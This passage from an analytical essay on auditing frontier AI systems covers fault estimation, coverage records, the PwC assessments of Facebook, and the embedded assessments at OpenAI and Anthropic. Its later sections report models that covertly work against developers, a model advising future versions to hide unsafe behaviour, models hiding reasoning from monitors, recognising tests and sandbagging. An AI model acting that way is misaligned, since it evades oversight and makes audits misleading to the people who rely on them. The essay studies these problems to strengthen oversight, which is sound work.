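Comparing two auditors' lists of minor faults can also help estimate how many remain. Suppose one auditor finds ten, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second auditor found 40 per cent of the first one's faults, so its eight are probably about 40 per cent of the total, which would be 20. Together they have found 14, leaving about six. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both auditors tend to find the same easy faults, and the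 method can't reveal a type of fault that neither can see.

The commissioner should ask for a coverage record listing what the auditor tried, on which version of the system, with how much effort and with what result. The record should include failed and inconclusive tests, since a long list of successful tests may leave out the most important gap.

The record has to show which tools the auditor used, because an auditor may have a tool and ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues offered their AI investigator a simple text-completion tool, and in two-thirds of those attempts it never used the tool. When they gave it summaries of tests run by another AI system, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. Human auditors could also question a model less if their contract promised "access to the developer's own test results".

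A good record of an audit lets others run tests the auditor missed. The researcher who caught all three sabotaging models at Anthropic had not tried one type of prompt that would have led one of them to state its plan outright. A colleague with a full list of the prompts used could have noticed the omission and tried that type.

The record should also include the assumptions that the specification asked the auditor to state. If the commissioner is deciding whether training should continue, Barnett and Thiergart add the assumption that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for testers to stop. They see no way yet to predict how large that gap will be, or whether there will be one. They suggest that regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also say that many assumptions can't be justified yet, so a regulator who followed this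 advice would probably have to stop a good deal of frontier development.

### Later incidents and the Facebook assessments

Commissioners can keep audit reports and compare them with what happens later. After an incident, they should ask whether the fault existed at the time of the audit, whether the audit covered it, and whether a competent auditor would have found it.

A period without incidents is much less informative. Suppose the insurer covers ten systems with clean reports, and each serious fault has a 20 per cent chance of causing a visible incident within a year. With the auditor from the original example, the chance of a year without incidents is 83 per cent. If the auditor had cleared every system without examining it, the chance would still be 66 per cent. The insurer would need many more systems or many years to tell a careful auditor from one who clears everything.

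An incident can reveal a lot about how an audit went wrong. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside party assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' information.

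During that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was collecting Facebook users' data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. Its *FOIA Cases* dates the data collection to between 2014 and 2016, and EPIC (2018) put the number of users affected at 87 million. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, Facebook had known about the data transfer since 2015, yet it still received a clean report.

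The opinion helps explain how this could happen. According to PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), the firm examined an assertion by Facebook's management "based on Company-specific criteria". If those criteria barely covered what outside apps did with users' data, PwC could have done everything it promised and still missed the problem. In the calculation, a fault that the criteria leave out has a detection rate of zero, so a clean report should not make a reader any less worried about it.

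PwC may instead have examined outside apps and missed the transfer, or learned of it and decided it didn't affect the conclusion. Readers of the published assessment couldn't tell, because heavy redactions hid what PwC had studied. A coverage record would at least have shown whether PwC looked at outside apps.

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy settings and done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the United States had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

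This is one famous failure, so it doesn't show how often privacy assessments go wrong. But readers of clean reports under the Illinois law should find out what the developer's own framework leaves out before they feel reassured.

### Penalties and delayed payment

A contract that penalises the auditor for every clean report that proves wrong would be unfair to honest auditors. Suppose the insurer's contract charges the auditor $20 million whenever a serious fault comes to light in a system it cleared. Even if the auditor works honestly, 9.5 per cent of the systems it clears are faulty. If one in five of those faults surfaces while the contract still applies, the auditor can expect to pay about $380,000 per clean report, more than a third of a $1 million fee. It would have to raise its price, turn down the work, or add so many reservations that the report was useless.

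The penalty should therefore depend on what the auditor did. Reasonable grounds include testing the wrong version, skipping work the contract required, claiming tests that never took place, or leaving a known fault out of the report. An auditor who searched properly but missed a hard-to-find fault shouldn't be penalized.

A clawback (a right to demand money back) may be hard to enforce against a small auditor that has already spent the fee. A simpler arrangement is for a neutral party to hold part of the fee, perhaps 20 per cent, and pay it to the auditor after two years unless a re-inspection has found one of the listed failures. If the developer held the money, it could use it to punish a critical auditor. As with any deduction from the fee, the same rules must apply to reports that find faults.

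### An acceptance checklist

The commissioner can go through these questions before it accepts a clean report and pays the rest of the fee.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the report name the claim, the exact version tested and an expiry date? | Return it |
| Did someone other than the developer set or challenge the criteria? | Treat whatever the criteria leave out as unexamined |
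| Has the auditor found planted faults of the relevant kind, among sound examples? | Assume a low detection rate |
| Does the coverage record show the tools used, the effort spent and what went untested? | Ask for it, and withhold payment until it arrives |
| Did a person read the most suspicious results, as well as the summaries? | Have someone read them now |
| Has another team, using different methods, repeated part of the work? | Don't count further reports from the same auditor as new evidence |
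| Can the auditor explain every change between the draft and the final report? | Ask to see the draft |
| Using the low end of the auditor's likely detection rate, is the remaining chance of a fault still acceptable? | Order more work, or decide as if there had been no audit |

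## The first embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic

Readers will soon be able to try such a checklist on real reports, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to let outside assessors work in-house. The two companies chose different kinds of assessor and offered them different access.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Among other steps, he proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models' alignment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow,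 and he too promised "employee-like access".

Taken literally, this is a large promise, because employees can usually read internal messages, look into something odd they noticed in passing, and ask a colleague about it over lunch.

Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. The document's author, Lama Ahmad, leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document builds on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a company adequately manages the risks of some activity. A safety case consists of safety claims and must state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

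Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the four areas that OpenAI wants outsiders to assess:

1. Safety cases for training, internal use and release. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception.
2. Safeguards, including whether they survive jailbreaks and how agents interact with access controls.
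3. Dangerous abilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.
4. Serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

The principles call for clearly defined claims, transparent methods, and competent and independent assessors. Under them, OpenAI would get time to fix faults before publication and could request redactions. They also call for access that is proportionate and respects legal, security and intellectual property limits. Assessing one claim does not usually justify the access an employee has, so OpenAI had in effect qualified Altman's promise before it announced any assessors.

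### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, while it was still finalising contracts with assessors. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers say the official reasons were pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

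Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

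OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, in a statement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes from the Wall Street Journal. It later told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that they had broken its policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' public letter described. In the full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and repeated its commitment to embedded assessors.

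Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did, and they have an obvious interest in people believing their version. METR declined to comment.

Either account gives OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be careful around assessors. An employee can lose a job for talking to an outsider too much, if the researchers are right, or can break a rule about sensitive information while meaning well, if OpenAI is. A contract for an embedded assessment should therefore specify what employees may tell the assessors, and the developer should promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms. Protecting only the auditor from retaliation isn't enough, because the developer could still dismiss employees who talk to the auditor.

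### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same week over what he called a "loss of control" of its systems. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

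The table follows the assessors' own terms where they have published them, and OpenAI's description otherwise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and a review by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), include long extracts from both. METR will examine reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for its attempts at tasks.

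| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | What do the models' internals reveal about problems in training? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? A further assessment would cover monitoring | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
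| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Not reported | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Number not reported | Number not reported | Number not reported; OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, rewards, monitoring systems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A few models and their written reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
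| Contact with employees | Those OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | Not reported | Not reported | Not covered in its published terms |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | METR says it takes no funding from AI companies | None; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
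| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | After redaction | One report, on released models only |
| Intended reader | OpenAI and the public | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public; a board committee gets the full text |

The agreement with METR is looser than the others. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct the assessments and has "preliminarily agreed" to the monitoring assessment. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) highlights a footnote in the announcement where OpenAI concedes that the work will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October.

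OpenAI's first phase covers only part of its September list. Apollo, METR and Transluce will examine how models behave in training and internal use, and whether OpenAI's checks would catch bad behaviour. None of the four assessors in this phase is assigned to measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to investigate the next serious incident. Other outsiders already do some of that work, but a good report from these four would not be reassurance about those dangers.

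The time allowed is long by past standards. Six people working for four months comes to roughly 500 person-days, whereas the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. Transluce's six weeks exceed the 20 working days that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues treat as a minimum, although they run over Christmas.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's task comes closest to a proper specification. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning roughly that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

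1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-team attacks do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Evidence could refute each of these claims. A training task that rewarded a model for evading its monitor would count against the claim about incentives, and a single confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use.

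Apollo and OpenAI need to agree beforehand on what counts as subversion. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI has already published a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If the assessment covers that model and such instructions count as subversion, Apollo starts with strong evidence against at least one claim. If they don't count, a finding of "no subversion" will mean less than most readers will assume.

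The claim about internal use is very hard to confirm by sampling. Suppose OpenAI's agents run 100,000 internal sessions a day (an invented figure), or 12 million over 120 days. As with the insurer's coding agent, finding no attempts in a random sample of 30,000 sessions would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, so there could still have been up to 1,200 attempts.

An automated monitor that scans every session could do much better. If it has an 80 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would miss both of two attempts only 4 per cent of the time. If it scanned all 12 million sessions and flagged no real attempts, that would therefore be good evidence that there had been at most one.

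But a model that has learned to hide its reasoning might escape the monitor every time. The evidence for the claim about internal use therefore depends on the claim that reasoning would be detectable, and Korbak says OpenAI is losing the ability to detect it. If Apollo can't establish detectability, it shouldn't put much weight on finding no attempts, or on finding no subversion in tests.

Apollo's conclusions will also apply only to the models and periods it agreed on with OpenAI. A developer could pass the assessment on all four claims and then train a new model with different rewards.

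### Attested statements and redactions

Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer without that approval would be unable to raise something with Apollo in confidence.

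Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, publish the fact on its own authority. If the records don't settle the matter, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a statement.

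This rule has some merit, because employees misremember things or know only part of the story, and a company will find it harder to back away from a formal statement than from an informal remark. But in making the request, Apollo also reveals to OpenAI what somebody said, and with only a short list of approved employees, it may be easy to work out who. The rule works best for facts that leave some record, and badly for an engineer's opinion that a safety review was rushed, which OpenAI is unlikely to attest to and Apollo may be unable to prove.

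Under Apollo's published terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Some press reports have wrongly said that OpenAI may withhold findings for that reason. OpenAI may also refuse Apollo access because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because the data could make it look bad.

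The terms let OpenAI remove confidential evidence supporting a conclusion. A reader might learn that training rewarded subversion without learning which tasks did so or how often. Apollo can say how much the redactions matter, but readers will largely have to trust its assessment.

Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. If the internal model lies to its users and the released models don't, the public report can describe only the released models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but an insurer or a customer wouldn't see them.

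Transluce secured some useful protections in return. It will publish every request it made for further access, whether OpenAI approved it, and how any refusal affected the conclusions. Other assessors could publish the same list with almost no effort, and it helps readers see where an assessor might have found no problems only because the developer refused access. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, though Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

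### Anthropic's appointment of Accenture

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic became the first of the two companies to announce an embedded assessment, saying that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

Anthropic has promised broader access than any of OpenAI's agreements provide. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training and speak directly to staff. But Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out and that no standards existed for how evaluators should report their findings. It did not announce a list of claims for Accenture to test.

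Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Anthropic and Accenture each also expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. At the $460,000 per person that AVERI's budget implies, one company's $200 million a year would employ about 430 people, which may be more than the number of specialists now at dedicated assessment bodies. If the companies do spend this money, how quickly they can train people will limit how fast that capacity grows.

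Accenture is also one of Anthropic's large commercial partners. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients choose Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

The open letter on embedded evaluators, published on the day of the appointment, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies. Accenture fails that condition. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture also signed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it a reason to keep the whole industry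 happy.

The earlier formula for honest reporting illustrates the problem. Suppose Accenture's future business with Anthropic is worth $1 billion, and reporting a serious fault raises the chance of losing it by ten percentage points (both figures are invented). The expected cost of reporting is $100 million. If concealing the fault carried a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion for honesty to be in Accenture's financial interest. Accenture is at least large enough to lose that much, since it has a reputation with many other clients to protect, but a small non-profit could never pay such a sum.

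Anthropic was already discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money, when it partnered with Accenture. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the partnership is not exclusive for either company. Anthropic has since given METR access, according to UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

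Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. The ties could still affect its judgement, but they are weaker than Accenture's because METR loses no fee or sales when it criticises Claude.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

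Transluce says its access in its own pilot will include information that outside evaluators haven't generally had, but is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

Critics say the same of the whole programme. In another NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said it would be odd for an employee to have no Slack access and to be able to discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

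Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approves the individual researchers. It also says Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Transluce's published terms don't mention interviews, so it may have less contact with staff than Mother Jones reports, or may have agreed on that contact separately.

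OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Ahmad argues that OpenAI is giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims.

Ahmad has a point, because Apollo will see training rewards and records of OpenAI's interventions, which are more useful for its four claims than a year of informal conversation in the office. Even at their highest access level, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues ask only for a breakdown of the training data. Goodfire's work on model internals may also go further than any outsider had gone with a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January.

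The disagreement is partly about what an embedded assessor is for. To check a written claim, an assessor needs the relevant records and enough freedom to test them. To find a problem nobody has thought of, an assessor needs to be free to explore without a specific target, and the only clue may be a remark on Slack. OpenAI has mostly commissioned the first kind of work, although "employee-like access" was supposed to allow both.

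Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and voluntarily allowed valuable work. He also concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right. OpenAI could still meet the commitment in a later phase, and Transluce says it and OpenAI intend a follow-up with broader and deeper access in early 2027.

### The commissions compared

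None of the five commissions does well on every test that a careful commissioner would apply.

| Assessor | Purpose | Payment | Specification | Access | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Clear: test claims that support OpenAI's safety cases | Unclear | Good: four claims that evidence could refute | Deep, within agreed models and periods | Fair: two reports, but some evidence may be missing |
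| Goodfire | Clear, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Weak: a service, with no stated claim | Apparently very deep into the models | Weak |
| METR | Clear: find misbehaviour that OpenAI missed | Good | Fair: METR sets priorities within one run | Narrower than METR wanted | Depends on what it can publish |
| Transluce | Clear: judge OpenAI's own tests | Good, apart from the free computing | Fair: a clear question, but no pass mark | Selected material; more on request | Fair: a list of refused requests, but nothing on internal models |
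| Accenture | Broad: several jobs at once | Poor: Anthropic pays, and the two share a business | Weak: details unsettled at the announcement | Best on paper | Unclear: no reporting rules at the announcement |

Goodfire's engagement probably isn't an audit. OpenAI says that Goodfire will help its researchers monitor and debug training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire might accept a later offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers shouldn't count it as independent assurance.

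Transluce's case shows that refusing payment doesn't remove every reason to please the developer. Its 2027 follow-up depends on terms it has not finalised with OpenAI. An assessor who wants the deeper access may hesitate to embarrass OpenAI in January, much as a paid auditor may before a contract renewal. OpenAI could remove this pressure by committing to the second assessment and its terms before it sees the first report.

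Transluce's terms also don't specify what OpenAI must do if its alignment tests turn out to be poor. The board committee will receive the full findings and could demand better tests, but the terms don't require it to. A commissioner that wanted the assessment to affect its decisions would decide in advance which models it would keep from release, or withdraw from internal use, if the tests that cleared them proved unreliable.

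If an insurer could rely on only one of these engagements, Apollo's would be the best choice for checking a stated claim about OpenAI's models, provided Apollo first disclosed who pays for the work and whether OpenAI buys its monitoring software. Evaluators with the access Anthropic has promised, comparable to an employee's, would be better placed than the assessors at OpenAI to find problems that nobody has thought to look for, because they could follow up clues that no contract had specified.

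OpenAI's programme had produced no published findings by the end of November. Boise State Public Radio says outside evaluators have already provided insight into the companies' work, and mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, but doesn't say who wrote it. Transluce will finish its six weeks in mid-January at the earliest. Apollo announced its pilot without a start date, so the four months are unlikely to end before spring, although its report on training incentives could appear sooner.

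## Which problems are peculiar to AI

Accenture's business ties to Anthropic create a conflict of interest that any accountant would recognise, but accounting has no obvious equivalent of a model that hides its reasoning from Apollo's assessors. A commissioner can copy remedies for familiar problems from other industries, but unfamiliar ones may need research before anyone can write a useful contract clause.

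The table compares each problem with its nearest precedent outside AI.

| Problem | Nearest precedent | What AI adds | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client pays | Factory audits in Gujarat | Little | Common to all audit markets |
| Readers can't see the quality | Company accounts, car repairs | Little | Common to all audit markets |
| The scope leaves out the fault | PwC's assessments of Facebook | Little | Common to all audit markets |
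| Few clients | Auditors who relied on a few large clients | Only a handful of frontier developers | Common, but sharper in AI |
| Scarce experts | Most young technical fields | Auditors and developers compete for the same people | Common, but sharper in AI |
| Rapid change | Software | An update can undo a finding within days | Common, but sharper in AI |
| Missing standards | The early years of company audits | No standard for a rigorous frontier audit | Common, but sharper in AI |
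| A low score may reflect the tester | Attempts to break into a client's network | Better tools keep raising what the same model can do | Common, but sharper in AI |
| Findings help attackers | Security holes in software | More companies to warn, and harder repairs | Common, but sharper in AI |
| The product recognises the test | Cars programmed to recognise emissions tests | Nobody has to intend it | Peculiar to AI |
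| The product holds back | Factory workers who slowed down when timed | The product does it, not the staff | Peculiar to AI |
| The auditor's tool shares the fault | Auditors who rely on the client's own internal auditors | The tool may be the audited model | Peculiar to AI |
| The test harms outsiders | The safety test that led to the Chernobyl disaster | The tested system finds its own victims | Peculiar to AI, in part |

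### Problems that other audit markets share

AI developers can influence their auditors much as clients do in other fields, even when they pay no fee. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident took no payment from OpenAI. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

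Rapid change is a bigger problem for AI auditors than for accountants, partly because most readers of an AI audit want to know what the system will do next. An accountant reports on a year that has ended, and that year's sales will not change.

AI auditing also still lacks a standard, two years after the researcher Deb Raji raised the problem at a workshop in October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports her complaint that AI auditors had little standardisation and no protection against retaliation.

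Shortages of standards and staff should ease if funding continues, as they have in other industries, but problems caused by the models themselves could get worse as the models improve.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and limit pollution properly only during it. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how to protect AI evaluations from deception under the name "the Volkswagen problem".

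The comparison fits a developer that deliberately trains its model to behave well in tests, but a model can also learn to do this without anyone at the company wanting it to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models that reason about how they will be graded or supervised. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from training meant to make it more capable. That is not very surprising, since training rewards high scores and a model that works out what the grader wants will often score higher.

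An AI system may behave better when it is being tested, even if nobody designed it to. People do this too, but auditors could previously assume that a product would do it only if somebody had built it to. Volkswagen's investigators could look for the software that detected the emissions test and the engineers who wrote it, whereas an auditor of an AI system may find neither.

A developer could therefore truthfully promise that it never trained its model to detect tests, and still supply a model that detects them. A contract should instead require the developer to measure how often the model recognises tests and to disclose the result. Intent can also be unclear. A developer that notices the model detecting tests more often during training, and does nothing because the scores look good, bears some blame even though it didn't program the behaviour.

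### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. A common score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way with 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

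In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores don't show how much models improved in between. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

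A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. Researchers therefore also count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning. Anthropic reported that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

This count can badly mislead an auditor. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent. Yet spontaneous mentions fell from 11 to 2.3 per cent, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a smaller rise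 in the institute's testing, from 72 to 80 per cent, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the measure.

Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem of models recognising tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's internal activity when the sign would appear, using ten simple detectors and two kinds of more elaborate tool. None did so reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues to recognise tests.

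### What recognition does to a clean report

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what it does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* relays Anthropic's report that suppressing the model's internal signals of test awareness made it modestly more willing to help with misuse. A possible innocent explanation, according to Anthropic, is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse in real life. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers.

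A newer model may react more strongly to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent). The post describes a few days' work, which its author calls very tentative.

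If faulty models behave better in tests, a clean report loses much of its value. In the earlier example, a clean report from an auditor who reported 60 per cent of serious faults lowered the insurer's figure from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Now suppose that half of the faulty systems recognise all the tests and behave well in all of them.

Out of 1,000 systems, the auditor clears all 100 of the faulty ones that recognise tests, 40 of the other 100 faulty ones and, as before, 760 sound ones. Nearly 16 per cent of its clean reports then cover a faulty system. A second, independent auditor would have cut the original figure to about 4 per cent. Here the share falls only to about 14 per cent, because the same 100 systems pass again, and more auditors would help little if those systems recognised their tests too.

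A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and 5 to 23 per cent of the real ones.

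The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the genuine warnings for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly and studied only six models. Still, an auditor can't simply assume that a model performs better in tests than in real use and adjust the result downwards.

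Independent engineers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, and Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo wants AI auditors to do something similar. He told Krywko that they need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objects that sampling real use won't let anyone anticipate new problems.

Both are right, because the two methods suit different questions. Logs of real use are good evidence about ordinary behaviour, which is why the insurer's specification relied on them. They contain few of the rare situations in which a model might be tempted to misbehave, and nobody should wait for a real attempt to build a weapon before testing how a model responds. Auditors can replay real conversations with small changes, but OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated replies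 from its tools. Newer models may also recognise test settings that earlier ones took to be real, so auditors will have to keep paying for more realistic tests.

### Low scores and sandbagging

Two teams that test the same AI model may get different results, because the result depends on how well each team elicits the model's abilities, and even on the token budget the team allows. This is less of a problem in a field like battery testing, where competent laboratories that measure the same battery should get almost the same capacity.

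A weak audit that finds no problems can make an AI system look safe. This problem isn't peculiar to AI, since a company that hires a mediocre hacker to attack its network may also mistake the hacker's failure for good security. It is worse in AI because better prompts and software keep appearing.

Even measurements of evaluation awareness depend on elicitation. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind some test conversations, it labelled at most 5 per cent of them as tests, but it labelled over 89 per cent as tests when asked where the same conversations came from. A fixed set of questions worked well for some models and poorly for others, so they chose the best questions for each model separately.

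Factory workers once sandbagged by slowing down when engineers timed them, because a fast time could raise their quotas. But before AI, product testers had little reason to worry about sandbagging unless the manufacturer had cheated, because a product such as a battery cannot underperform on purpose. IAPS warns that if nobody catches a sandbagging model, the developer may release it with too few safeguards and too little monitoring.

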